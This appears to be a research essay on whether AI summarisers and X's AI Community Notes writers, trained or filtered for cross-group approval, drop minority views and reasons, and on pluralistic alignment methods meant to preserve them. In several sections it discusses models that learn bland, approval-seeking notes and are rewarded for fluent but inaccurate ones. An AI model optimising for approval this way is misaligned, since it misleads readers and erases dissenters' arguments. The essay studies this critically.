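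The researchers collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives, and asked participants whether their view differed from that of most people in the US. Every model's summaries represented those who answered yes less well than the rest. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. By the researchers' conversion, a gap of 0.08 equals about 0.6 of a point on the five-point scale that the human raters used, which is a noticeable loss but far from complete erasure.

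A further test is more relevant to the problem of missing reasons. The researchers sorted opinions on tariffs into for, against and neutral, then used embeddings to find the tenth of each camp whose reasoning was least like their neighbours'. One person, for example, supported tariffs because they restart conversations about race and ethnicity. For most models, summaries represented these people less well too, by an average of 0.03 on tariffs. A similar test on the AI question found a gap of 0.04. For random groups of the same size, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size does not explain the result.

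A measure of stance like the one used for the Habermas Machine would have missed the loss on tariffs, because people with unusual reasons can hold the same position as everyone else in their camp. The groups identified by the two definitions of a minority also overlapped by less than 10 per cent. Many people who considered themselves a minority had written fairly common opinions, and many with rare reasons did not realise how rare those reasons were. Neither test identifies principled dissent directly. For example, using AI to help ferment kombucha is an unusual answer to a question about AI, but it is not an objection.

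The scoring model is another limitation. Its scores correlated only moderately with human judgments, at about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model. It may also be less accurate for unusual opinions because its training data included fewer of them. A short summary of 1,000 opinions has to leave out most individual reasons, so whether it is unfair to score rare ones lower depends on what the summary is for. A minister who wants to know what could go wrong with a tariff may need a reason that only three people thought of, even if leaving it out would matter little in a summary of what most people think.

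*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* also found that summaries improved as the number of opinions rose to about 100 but not beyond that, so adding more opinions will not by itself close the gap. Simulated participants may not help either, and testing mediators on them calls for caution, because *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that such groups exaggerate agreement. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that researchers should evaluate such systems by the quality of deliberation instead of user satisfaction, and develop ways to represent diverse views without collapsing them into a false consensus.

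The researchers asked the 18 models only for summaries and did not reward them for cross-group approval in this task. Some minority reasons therefore go missing even without selection or training for agreement. A study that found such reasons missing from a consensus-trained model's output could not attribute the whole loss to the reward. It would need to compare that output with summaries of the same opinions by the same model without that training.

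## Using cross-group approval as a reward for AI writers

A language model can drop a minority's reasons from a summary even if nobody has trained it to seek agreement, and rewarding it for agreement might make this worse. In 2025 Li and colleagues proposed such a reward for models that write Community Notes, in a method called reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF). X has since opened Community Notes to AI writers, and by June 2026 they were writing more than half of the notes X displayed. It is unclear how closely X's own AI writer follows the proposal.

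### From predicted ratings to a reward

Under RLCF, a reward model predicts how several kinds of user would rate a draft, and the reward is the expected note intercept calculated from those predictions. Predicting the ratings first keeps more information than predicting the intercept directly, because developers can see which users would rate a draft poorly and can combine the ratings differently if they dislike the result. Li and colleagues borrowed this step from Supernotes, an earlier system by some of the same researchers, which merges the notes already proposed for a post and uses a trained model to score the results. Supernotes only selects among finished texts, whereas RLCF would change the model that writes them.

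The designers would also have to decide how many ratings to simulate. In *Needs More Ratings*, Laprevotte (2026) calculates that X's penalty on large intercepts works like adding about nine imaginary ratings of zero to every note. A note whose real ratings average 0.5 above what the rest of the formula predicts scores 0.26 after ten ratings and 0.42 after fifty, and only the second score passes the 0.40 threshold. If the reward simulated as many ratings as each post's likely audience would give, a model that chose which posts to write notes on would gain by choosing popular ones.

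### Why strong training favours text nobody objects to

Suppose a post exaggerates how much a new speed limit delays drivers, in a town where most people oppose the limit. A model drafts two notes. One corrects the figure and cites the journey times. The other does the same and adds the minority's case for the limit, which is that it will save lives. The reward model predicts these ratings:

| Draft | Supporters of the limit | Opponents of the limit | Expected intercept |
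|---|---|---|---|
| Correction only | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Correction and the case for the limit | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

As in the earlier examples, the intercept is the average of the two camps' ratings minus a baseline of 0.3, ignoring the penalties. The extra sentence raises one camp's rating by 0.15 and lowers the other's by 0.25. Losses will often be larger than gains because ratings can't go above 1, so people who already like a note can't raise their ratings much, while its opponents can lower theirs a great deal.

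X would display either note, since both clear the threshold. Training is less forgiving, because the shorter draft earns 0.05 more every time the model writes it. Developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its original behaviour by subtracting a penalty for drifting away. Under the usual form of that penalty, a fully trained model writes each text with a probability proportional to

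*original probability × exp(reward / β)*

where *β* sets the strength of the penalty. If the model originally wrote the two drafts equally often, it will write the fuller one 27 per cent of the time when *β* is 0.05, and 0.7 per cent of the time when *β* is 0.01. The raters' opinions are the same in both cases. Stronger training has turned a slight preference into near-disappearance.

Laprevotte points out that under X's full formula, an extra favourable rating from someone who shares a note's viewpoint can even lower the note's intercept, because the formula then attributes more of the note's support to that viewpoint.

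The same pressure applies to every sentence that one camp would mark down. It leads to the most useful note that neither camp minds, not to an empty one, because raters also mark down notes that miss the point. Such a note gives readers what they need when a photograph is misdated, but when people disagree about whether a speed limit is worth the delay, it may leave out their arguments.

But the result depends on how opponents rate a fair account of the other side. If the fuller note attributed the argument to the limit's supporters, and opponents therefore rated it 0.75 instead of 0.55, its expected intercept would be 0.55. Training would then favour the draft that includes the minority's case. RLCF would remove dissent only to the extent that raters rate a note lower for reporting it.

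### The proposed reward for novelty

Li and colleagues expected a naive version of RLCF to produce a bland style, which they called "optimally inoffensive". That style might also devalue more expressive human writing. As a remedy, they suggest rewarding the model for novelty as well as for predicted score. A note could earn the extra reward through an unusual style or a different approach to framing or research, and the model could learn from notes written by people.

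In the speed-limit example, a novelty bonus of more than 0.05 would give the fuller draft the higher reward. But an odd turn of phrase might earn the bonus as easily as an argument that other notes leave out. A model could then produce notes that differ in tone and structure but all omit the same reason. To protect dissent, the bonus would have to depend on whether people who hold the minority view recognise their case in the note.

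Li and colleagues also suggest grouping near-identical notes on a post and giving raters a small, varied selection. Raters would then see more of the available arguments, but a dissenting note would still need cross-group approval to appear on the post.

The paper sets out a research agenda and does not train a model, so the bland style is a prediction. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) does report training with RLCF, but it uses the name for a different method. That method's reward comes from citations of scientific papers, which don't require approval from opposing groups.

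### X's AI note writers

X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025, through an interface that outside developers can use. Human contributors still rate the AI-written notes, and X scores them with the same formula as human-written notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who are on the team that runs the system, describe it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*.

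To be admitted, a new AI writer must pass checks on its 50 most recent notes. At least 95 per cent must have working links, and a classifier must find no harassment or abuse in at least 98 per cent. A model called ClaimOpinion, which X trained on past ratings, then predicts whether raters would find the notes helpful, based on whether they address the post's claims without adding opinion. At least 30 per cent of the notes must score above the bottom fifth of notes that X has displayed. Admission therefore depends on predicted approval, before any contributor has rated the writer's work.

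After admitting an AI writer, X sets its daily limit on notes according to its hit rate. To calculate this rate, X takes the number of the writer's notes that it displayed, subtracts the number that raters rejected, and divides by the total. The calculation covers 14 days and leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings. A writer with a hit rate of 10 per cent can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20 per cent can submit 500. Human contributors have no such quota, and their average hit rate would be about 1.4 per cent on a similar calculation.

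The largest AI writer is X's own Community Writer. In June 2026 it wrote 41 per cent of proposed notes and 52 per cent of displayed ones. It uses several models to avoid taking up raters' time with notes that would fail. One predicts whether a post is likely to get a displayed note. Others, called rejectors, screen the drafts. One rejector estimates whether raters will find a draft helpful, and another compares it with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures.

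These filters remove far more than the raters do. The largest feed of candidate posts contained 682,889 posts that month. The post filter passed 116,649 of them, and the Community Writer drafted notes for 76,787. It submitted notes on 8,981 posts, and X displayed notes on 946 of them. The public data includes submitted notes that raters turn down, but drafts that a rejector blocks never become proposed notes, so this kind of withholding is much harder to study.

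Filtering continues after a note is submitted, with a deletion model that checks incoming ratings every minute. It can withdraw a note after as few as three ratings if it predicts with high confidence that the note will fail. The model uses separate counts of ratings from people at each end of the viewpoint scale and in the middle, so early negative ratings from one side could get a note withdrawn before many of its supporters have seen it.

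AI writing has grown quickly. Columbia Journalism Review reported an early count in which eight AI accounts wrote 5 to 10 per cent of visible notes each day. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the think tank R Street Institute, puts the AI share of displayed notes at 13.9 per cent between September 2025 and March 2026. By May, the news site Indicator was reporting that bots wrote half of displayed notes, and it described their operators as a small group of hobbyists and researchers. In October, DiResta's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) reported that X itself ran the six dominant AI writers.

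Li and colleagues were counting on human writers to keep some variety in the notes, and this concentration weakens that safeguard. Of the posts that had a displayed note in June 2026, 42 per cent had no human-written proposal, so any variety on those posts had to come from the AI writers. Miller and colleagues infer that contributors saw the AI note and were satisfied with it, which may well be right.

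### Whether the filters avoid contested subjects

The quota gives developers a reason to avoid difficult topics. If a writer's notes have a hit rate of 20 per cent on scams and 10 per cent on immigration, its developer could submit 500 notes a day by writing only about scams, but 50 by writing only about immigration.

The Community Writer's post filter could learn a similar preference without anyone intending it. It learns from posts that did and did not receive a displayed note, and X has displayed notes on immigration about a quarter as often as notes on scams. The filter also uses the outcomes of earlier notes on the same author's posts. Notes on posts by prominent partisans have rarely appeared, so the filter may also skip their next posts. The AI writer may then seldom attempt arguments that rarely succeeded when people wrote the notes.

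It is unclear whether this happens. In the largest feed, the filter dropped about a quarter of the posts on which a human-written note succeeded, so it does discard posts where agreement was possible. Miller and colleagues break down displayed notes by topic and writer, but don't report what the filters discard on each topic. Comparing the topics before and after each filter would show whether contested subjects lose more posts. Indicator wrote in May that AI contributors' topics and languages "reflect the bias of their algorithmic setup", but that claim is about AI writers generally and doesn't isolate the effect of the filters.

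R Street Institute offers some data on how notes fare once writers have submitted them:

| Subject | AI notes displayed (%) | Human notes displayed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All notes | 18.0 | 8.9 |
| Politics | 15.8 | 5.7 |
| War and conflict | 13.2 | 7.1 |
| Misinformation | 19.9 | 8.6 |
| Celebrities and entertainment | 22.2 | 11.2 |

AI writers write notes on contested subjects, and X displays these notes more often than human ones. Political notes by AI writers do 12 per cent worse than the average AI note, while those by humans do 36 per cent worse than the average human note. On war, AI notes have the larger drop, at 27 per cent below their average compared with 20 per cent for human notes. R Street concludes that AI writers can extend corrections on divisive topics. However, AI writers may also be choosing easier posts within each topic, and these figures don't show whether they are.

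The overall gap is also smaller than it looks, because 17.6 per cent of human notes argue that a post is not misleading, and X never displays those notes. AI writers can only write about posts they classify as misleading. Without the notes arguing that a post is not misleading, the human rate would be about 10.9 per cent.

R Street prefers another measure, the share of notes rated helpful among those that received a verdict, which is 88.8 per cent for AI notes and 68.5 per cent for human notes. This is a poor measure for studying dissent because it leaves out every note that never received a verdict, including those that X's polarisation filter blocked because their support came mainly from one side. R Street divides the undecided AI notes into those the filter blocked and 7,040 that too few people had rated. If those two groups cover all the undecided notes, the filter blocked about 15,400,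 or roughly half of all the notes the AI writers submitted. The high success rate therefore applies only to a minority of AI notes, which had already avoided a political split.

DiResta's experience suggests that good wording can achieve little on some subjects. DiResta built an AI writer for the 2026 US midterms. Several models choose posts, draft corrections and check one another's work, and DiResta approved each note before submission. AI systems had written some of the failed corrections to the Los Angeles rumour, and DiResta concluded that raters may not approve a correction even if it is accurate and neutrally worded.

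The writer also had trouble finding evidence because state and local government websites often block automated access. It had to wait for journalists or fact-checkers to repeat what election officials had already published. This could disadvantage some minority positions regardless of the reward, since a view with few accessible sources is harder for an AI writer to support.

### How raters with different views judge AI notes

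Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They used 108,169 ratings to compare the 1,614 notes it published with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. They built the writer from existing models with instructions to look for sources across the political spectrum, and did not train it on cross-group approval. Its results therefore show how raters respond to careful AI prose, but not what RLCF would add.

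With "not helpful" scored as 0 and "helpful" as 1, raters in the middle of the viewpoint scale scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones. The advantage was almost as large among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones, and it shrank towards both extremes. In Li and Bakker's fitted equation, it reaches zero at about 0.55 on the right of the viewpoint scale, and human notes score higher beyond that point. However, a simple curve like this may be unreliable at its ends.

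These differences fit the worry that AI prose suits moderate readers best. The cited sources may also explain some of the differences. The AI notes cited Reuters, the BBC and Snopes several times as often as the human notes did, while human contributors relied more on posts from X. People who distrust established news outlets may have reacted to the links more than to the wording.

X displayed 13.07 per cent of the AI notes and 18.02 per cent of the human ones. This comparison favours the human notes, which usually came earlier and received more ratings (a median of 51 against 22). Li and Bakker therefore recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then had a modest advantage, averaging 0.21 against 0.18 for the human notes. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, the two ratings matched 71 per cent of the time, and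 the AI note was rated higher in 54.4 per cent of the remaining cases.

Raters who found fault with the AI notes were less likely to call them argumentative or speculative, and more likely to say that the post didn't need a note. But language software scored the AI notes as more negative in tone, and they were longer and harder to read. An "inoffensive" note may therefore contain a blunt correction, as long as it doesn't seem to take sides. The AI advantage was largest on health, conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, where writers can find authoritative sources for a blunt correction and where the correction often contradicts a minority's view.

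### What happens to raters' objections

X's collaborative notes, introduced in February 2026, let people influence an AI writer more directly. X's language model Grok drafts a note, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok revises it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 19,146 note versions produced by early May, using AI models to classify the suggestions and check whether Grok adopted them.

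Grok incorporated 37.7 per cent of suggestions that criticised a source but only 1.2 per cent of those that expressed a moral or personal judgment. It did not necessarily discard nearly all principled dissent, because many personal judgments don't belong in a short factual note, and an objector who supplied a missing fact would be counted in another category. But someone who disagrees about values has very little chance of changing the text.

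De and colleagues also found that, among 285 revisions that adopted at least one suggestion, scores rose less when the suggestions came from people far from the centre of the viewpoint scale. The difference was small (0.034), and the analysis doesn't prove that the suggestions caused it. A model trained to raise its score could still learn from such a pattern to discount people with unusual views, even when their objections were sound.

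Only 1.8 per cent of collaborative notes were rated helpful, compared with 14.1 per cent of other AI notes. De and colleagues attribute this partly to a lack of ratings, so the low figure does not show that accepting suggestions makes a note worse.

### When raters approve of inaccurate notes

Cross-group approval is useful as a reward only if people approve of good notes. Li and colleagues feared that a model trained on helpfulness scores would learn to write polished, seemingly neutral notes that were wrong. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Beyond the Crowd* that human raters often confuse fluent writing with factual accuracy.

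The researchers took 634 health notes that raters had judged helpful and had GPT-4.1 check them against their sources. About a quarter failed, either because the source was irrelevant or because the note misrepresented it. To dispute a claim that COVID vaccines had damaged people's hearts, one note cited a page about heart disease that didn't mention the vaccines. Two human experts reviewed 89 notes with relevant sources that had failed the accuracy check. They found claims the sources didn't support, distortions of what the sources reported, and overstated conclusions.

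This is good evidence that raters approve of notes that misuse their sources. The evidence that fluency explains their approval is weaker, because Wu and colleagues did not vary how well the notes were written. Raters may not have opened the links. A direct test would show raters the same unsupported claim in polished and clumsy versions. The bad citations also do not mean that a quarter of the notes were false. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which 97 per cent of the Community Notes examined on COVID vaccines were entirely accurate.

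Whatever the cause, a reward model trained on these ratings would learn to score such notes highly, and training would not reward the language model for checking its sources more carefully than raters do. A dissenter who pointed out the problem might not help, because a correction that was right but less polished could earn a lower reward than a note both camps liked.

### Direct evidence on trained models

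The deployed system closest to RLCF is CN Grok, one of the two models that write for the Community Writer. X's team trained it further on Community Notes data, using information about "what people previously found helpful". A note needs support from different viewpoints to count as helpful on X, so this training may well reward cross-group approval. But Miller and colleagues do not state the exact reward or mention one for novelty. CN Grok could have learned by imitating successful notes, or from a prediction of whether a note would succeed, without the intercept calculation that Li and colleagues proposed.

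CN Grok is also a specialised writer. Neither Li and colleagues nor Miller and colleagues identify a developer that says it trains a general-purpose assistant on cross-group approval. None of the studies of AI note writers compares how a model handles dissent before and after such training. The case that RLCF would erase dissent therefore rests on how the reward is calculated and what raters have approved in the past, rather than on direct measurement of a trained model.

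X is well placed to make that measurement. The Community Writer already has both CN Grok and Grok 4.20, a standard model without the specialised training, draft notes on the same posts. In June 2026, X allowed it to submit notes from both models on a random tenth of posts. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training, because the two models receive different instructions and the rejectors screen their drafts. X could give the same instructions to CN Grok and the model it was trained from, keep all their drafts on contested posts, and ask people who hold the minority view whether each draft includes their position and reasons. Other developers would find this harder, because X prohibits them from using its content to train or fine-tune foundation or frontier models.

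## How other training objectives treat minority views

Comparing CN Grok with the model it came from could show what its training removed, but not whether another kind of training would have removed less. Most developers of general-purpose assistants already train on human preferences in some form, so the effect of CN Grok's training on minority views should be compared with the effects of preference training and of newer objectives meant to protect those views.

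### Ordinary preference training

Ordinary preference training combines many people's ratings into one reward. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that the right way to combine them depends on the raters' role. If raters only apply the designers' standards to cases the designers have no time to judge, developers can treat disagreement as noise and go with the majority. If raters are a sample of the public, a 70/30 split is the information the developer wanted, and the reward model should learn the percentages. If raters have some authority as representatives of the public, the developer has to ask what is fair to outvoted raters. Coyne thinks a developer may have reason to give minority raters extra weight if they speak for the public, but probably not if they stand in for the designers.

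No weighting can help if the raters never see an answer they would prefer. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model offers raters four secular replies, their choices can't reveal that anyone wanted a religious one.

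Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel recommendations or help with writing, and chose among four answers. For most requests, three of the answers differed along one of two dimensions from research on world values, either from traditional to secular values or from emphasizing economic and physical security to emphasizing self-expression. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same requests and used another model to judge which values the answers favoured.

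In every country, people's preferences were spread widely around a balanced middle. Nearly all of the models' English answers leaned towards secular and self-expressive values, a region that held only 41 per cent of people's preference scores. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models' Hindi answers leaned the other way.

No developer is known to have trained any of these 21 models on cross-group approval, so a model's range of values can evidently be narrow without such training. Zhang and colleagues do not establish the cause, which could be the text the models first learned from, the choice of raters, the pooling of ratings or company policy. Most people's preferences were closer to the middle than the models' answers were, so the models did not simply adopt the majority's values.

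A further experiment shows how the narrowness can persist. The researchers tried to train two Llama models towards each end of the two dimensions, using a judge model to pick the preferred answers. When the candidate answers came from ordinary sampling, the trained models did little better than chance against the originals, even when 21 different models supplied the candidates. When the researchers instead asked a single model to "generate four responses that represent diverse values" and used those as candidates, the trained models won roughly 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons. The models could evidently express the less common values, but they seldom did so unless asked.

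Deliberately varying the candidates might also have widened the range of options available to the egalitarian welfare functions that Bakker and colleagues tested. Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters. At least ten people compared responses to each of 2,582 requests, so researchers can see how opinions divided on each one.

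*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* gives a more favourable account of preference training. It attributes most of the apparent loss of diversity to the model dropping unhelpful answers and combining what it would have said in several answers into one longer answer. A minority view might then appear less often as a whole answer but more often as part of one. That would be better for readers who see only one answer, provided the combined answer keeps the minority's reasons. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested don't seem to have combined values in this way, because their answers leaned consistently to one side.

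### Protecting the worst-served group

A developer can keep a separate reward for each group and decide how to combine the rewards. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, compared three ways to do this on small models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters. The first averages the groups' rewards, and the second uses only the lowest. The third, their own Adaptive Preference Pluralistic Alignment, tracks how well the model has served each group over time and gives more weight to groups it has served badly. Unlike the proposal to weight Community Notes raters by their predictability, this method does not base a group's weight on how consistently its members vote.

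The models received survey questions, such as whether Germany has too much influence in the EU, and either estimated the share of people choosing each option or ranked the options by popularity. They did not write prose. Another model, trained on survey data, predicted each group's answers, and the reward measured how closely the output matched those predictions. The table shows results for an international survey in which each country was a group. Each cell gives the average score across countries, then the score for the worst-served country.

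| Model and task | Average reward | Lowest reward | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, shares | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, shares | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.848 / 0.834 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, shares | 0.726 / 0.706 | 0.810 / 0.786 | 0.824 / 0.809 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ranking | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ranking | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
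| Qwen3-0.6B, ranking | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |

APPA did best on both measures in every row. Its largest gain for the worst-served country was 28 per cent over averaging, with Gemma on the ranking task. Training on the lowest reward was less reliable. It helped the worst-served country on all the ranking tasks, but it considerably lowered the average for Llama. When Gemma and Llama estimated shares, it did no better than averaging, even for the worst-served country.

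APPA did not always score best on a second survey, which grouped Americans by characteristics such as religion, income and party. The smallest model had a higher average score for estimated shares when trained on the lowest reward (0.823, against 0.780 with APPA). Llama's worst-served group also did slightly better under that method on the ranking task. The choice of formula can therefore make a real difference, unlike in the experiments by Bakker and colleagues, but the most egalitarian formula isn't always best for the group it is meant to protect.

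### Satisfying a group and stating its view

A model can score highly for its worst-served group without stating that group's view. Suppose 90 per cent of people in one country think Germany has too much influence, and 10 per cent in another country do. If the reward is the lowest score, the best single estimate is 50 per cent, which is 40 points off for each country, because any other estimate would be further off for one of them. This serves the two countries equally well, but a reader of the estimate learns neither country's opinion.

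Objectors may rate a courteous answer above a hostile one even if both leave out their argument. Training to raise the lowest rating would then make the answer more courteous without adding the argument. In their survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) warn against assuming that broad agreement, a publicly written constitution or better results for the worst-off group will preserve the range of disagreement. They recommend measuring the effect on that range separately.

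Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* that no one had directly tested whether Collective Constitutional AI improves the representation of viewpoints. Nor had anyone directly tested this for MaxMin-RLHF, an earlier method that trains on the worst-served group's reward.

### Three ways to keep disagreement visible

Some objectives train a model to represent disagreement. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate three of them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In their hypothetical city, 50 per cent of people want a broad expansion, 30 per cent want an expansion with exemptions and 20 per cent want no change.

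Under Overton pluralism, the model should give one answer that sets out all three positions. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions people treat as acceptable in public debate. Under distributional pluralism, the model's answers should match the spread of views in the population. If many people put the question to the model, about a fifth should get the case for no change. Under steerable pluralism, the model should adopt a stated perspective when told to, such as that of someone who puts access for people with limited mobility first.

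An Overton answer shows a minority's position to every reader. A distributional model shows it to some readers, in proportion to its support, and a steerable model shows it to anyone who asks for it.

### How well models cover the range of views

Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested eight models for Overton pluralism using ratings from 1,208 Americans, broadly representative by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person answered three of 60 questions about politics or personal values, rated how well the models' answers represented their perspective, and voted on other participants' opinions. The researchers grouped people by these votes, much as Polis does, and treated each group as a viewpoint. They counted an answer as covering a viewpoint if the group's average rating of it was at least 4 out of 5.

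The score is the share of viewpoints an answer covers. The researchers found six viewpoints on gun control. An answer that covered only the call for stricter laws, held by 61 per cent of participants, and a mixed position, held by about 5 per cent, would score two out of six, or 0.33. If the viewpoints were weighted by their support, the same answer would score about 0.66. The unweighted score therefore better reflects how well an answer covers minority views.

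The eight models' coverage scores averaged 0.39 and differed little. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it raises the score to only 0.69, so about three viewpoints in ten were missed by all eight. Coverage was lower on the 15 most political questions, where scores ranged from 0.22 to 0.36. Those questions also produced more viewpoints, almost ten per question on average.

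Much of what the models missed was not minority opinion. Answers that covered only the largest group's view would have a weighted score of 0.52, and only DeepSeek V3 scored higher. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that members of a large group may disagree about whether an answer represents them, which would make the threshold harder to reach. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that ordinary training simply favours the majority.

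A merit of the method is that dissenters judge whether an answer includes their view. But only about 60 people answered each question, so about six of them held each political viewpoint on average, and probably about three held the mixed position on guns. With groups this small, one or two harsh raters could decide whether the benchmark counted a minority as represented.

More pluralistic models also tended to seem more politically slanted in an earlier study that used some of the same questions. The correlation was −0.41 across only seven models and could easily be due to chance. The pattern is plausible, though, because a model can appear neutral by giving a single centrist answer that omits all other views. A developer who trained only for perceived neutrality might remove minority views without noticing.

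The models in this study date from mid-2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released stronger ones. To avoid repeating the survey for every new model, Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict people's ratings. Its ranking of the models on the political questions correlated closely with the human one (0.88). It made one large error, giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet a score of 0.33 when people's ratings gave it 0.23, the second lowest of the eight models.

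Such errors matter more once developers train for coverage. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes models trained to present a wider range of opinions, and uses a judge model to estimate how well each answer represents people. If the judge scores a certain style of answer too highly, that style can be counted as better coverage. People who hold the views in question therefore need to do some of the final checks.

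Full coverage also makes answers longer. If a political question has ten viewpoints and each gets one sentence for the position and one for the reasons, the answer is twenty sentences long. A user who wanted a quick reply may not finish it, and a developer who shortens it has to drop either some of the views or the reasons for them.

### Matching the distribution of opinion

Matching the population's answers avoids long replies, but a small error in the overall distribution can hide a large loss for a minority. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a group that splits 70, 20 and 10 per cent among three answers. A model that gives those answers 70, 30 and 0 per cent of the time misplaces only a tenth of its answers, but it never expresses the view that one person in ten holds.

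A model can match the overall distribution of opinion exactly and still be badly wrong about every group. Suppose 80 per cent of one half of a population and 20 per cent of the other half favour a proposal, so overall support is 50 per cent. A model that swaps the two figures still gets the total right, but its estimate for each half is off by 60 percentage points.

*Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared models' writing about books with the mix of points in people's writing, and concluded that covering many perspectives does not ensure that they appear in the right proportions. A one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 generally covered more perspectives than GPT-4.1, so larger models weren't necessarily better. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) compares models' output with individual people's responses without first sorting them into categories,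 which could help detect missing reasons that a fixed list of positions might leave out.

The main drawback of distributional pluralism for minority views is that most readers still don't see them. If a model gives the minority's case to one user in ten, the other nine may never learn that it exists.

### Models that adopt a stated perspective

Users of a steerable model can ask for the minority's case, but the model may produce a stereotype. Suppose 60 per cent of farmers support a policy, and a model gives supportive answers 50 per cent of the time, or 95 per cent when told to answer as a farmer. The instruction moves the model from 10 points below farmers' real level of support to 35 points above it. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend checking the model against real survey answers, including on questions where a group barely differs from everyone else.

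A developer could also give each group its own model. This would help groups whose needs don't show up in a national average, like the former prisoners who wrote rules for a model with the Collective Intelligence Project. But it could isolate them from everyone else. A minority's case could be stated perfectly in its own model's outputs and never appear in the majority's, and people on both sides would lose the chance to test their reasons against an opponent's.

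*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models covered fewer viewpoints once the user had revealed a belief. It split people's comments into separate claims and checked how many of them a model's answer included. A user who supports a proposal may therefore hear less about the objections to it than a user of the same model who hasn't stated a view.

### Three statements in ten

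An organiser could publish a slate of several statements instead of one joint statement, and give each group a share. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) defines a strict version of this idea, called balanced justified representation. If 100 residents share a slate of ten statements, the organiser must match ten residents to each statement. The slate fails if some other statement would bring ten or more residents all up to a level of satisfaction that none of them reaches with the statement they were matched to.

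Suppose 30 of the residents oppose a new bypass. They rate a full statement of their case 5 out of 5 and a mild compromise 3. If the slate contains only two full statements of their case, at most 20 opponents can be matched to them. At least ten opponents are then matched to the compromise or a statement they rate lower. The slate fails because all ten would rate another full statement of their case 5, so it needs a third one to pass. Under the bridging scores in the earlier 70/30 example, mild statements could have taken all ten places.

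This condition depends on how much more the opponents would like a statement of their own case than a mild statement, which could satisfy ordinary justified representation.

It can protect people's reasons for a position as well as the position itself. Suppose ten of the opponents object to the noise, ten to the loss of farmland and ten to the cost. If each group rates a statement of its own reason 5 and statements of the other two reasons 4, the slate must include all three statements. Five people who object because of nesting birds would be too few to claim a statement on a slate of ten, but enough on a slate of 20. Whoever sets the length of the slate therefore also decides which minorities can claim a place on it.

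Applying the condition requires a model to predict how strongly people would feel about statements that nobody has written yet. The predictions must also use a common scale, which the reward model of Bakker and colleagues did not ensure. To use the condition in training, a developer would have to reward a set of statements as a whole, because no single statement can satisfy it when the residents have several different arguments to make.

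### Representation in a ranked comment feed

The closest test of adding guaranteed representation to a bridging system used ranked comments. In *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025) took answers to ten questions from two Remesh sessions on campus protests, each with about 300 participants, and chose eight comments to highlight for each question. They ranked the comments by total approvals, by the lowest approval among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning participants, or by a text classifier that scores qualities such as respect, reasoning and compassion. They then repeated the selection while also requiring justified representation, which here protected like-minded groups of at least an eighth of the participants.

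The table shows the average share of participants who approved of none of the eight comments.

| Ranking method | Without the requirement | With the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Total approvals | 18% | 5% |
| Lowest approval across political groups | 15% | 4% |
| Text classifier | 4% | 2% |

Bridging alone left out nearly as many people as popularity did. The requirement removed most of that gap without using anyone's political label, because it works from the comments people approve of. It reserves space for people, unlike topic-aware bridging, which reserves space for subjects.

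Revel and colleagues also calculated how much bridging score a platform might lose by making its feed representative. In the worst case, a feed of ten comments could keep only a tenth of its score. The loss is much smaller if people fall into a few groups that each agree on something. With eight comments and two such groups, the unrestricted feed would score at most a third more than the representative one. In the experiment, it scored 6 per cent more on average. On every question, at most two comments were enough to meet the representation requirement, and the platform could choose the rest by bridging score.

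The text classifier's success was unexpected because it doesn't use votes. Revel and colleagues suggest that respectful and well-reasoned comments may appeal to many kinds of people, while a bridging score reflects only the groups it is given. But Remesh's software predicted most of the votes, and it may have predicted agreement with longer comments, which the classifier may also have scored higher.

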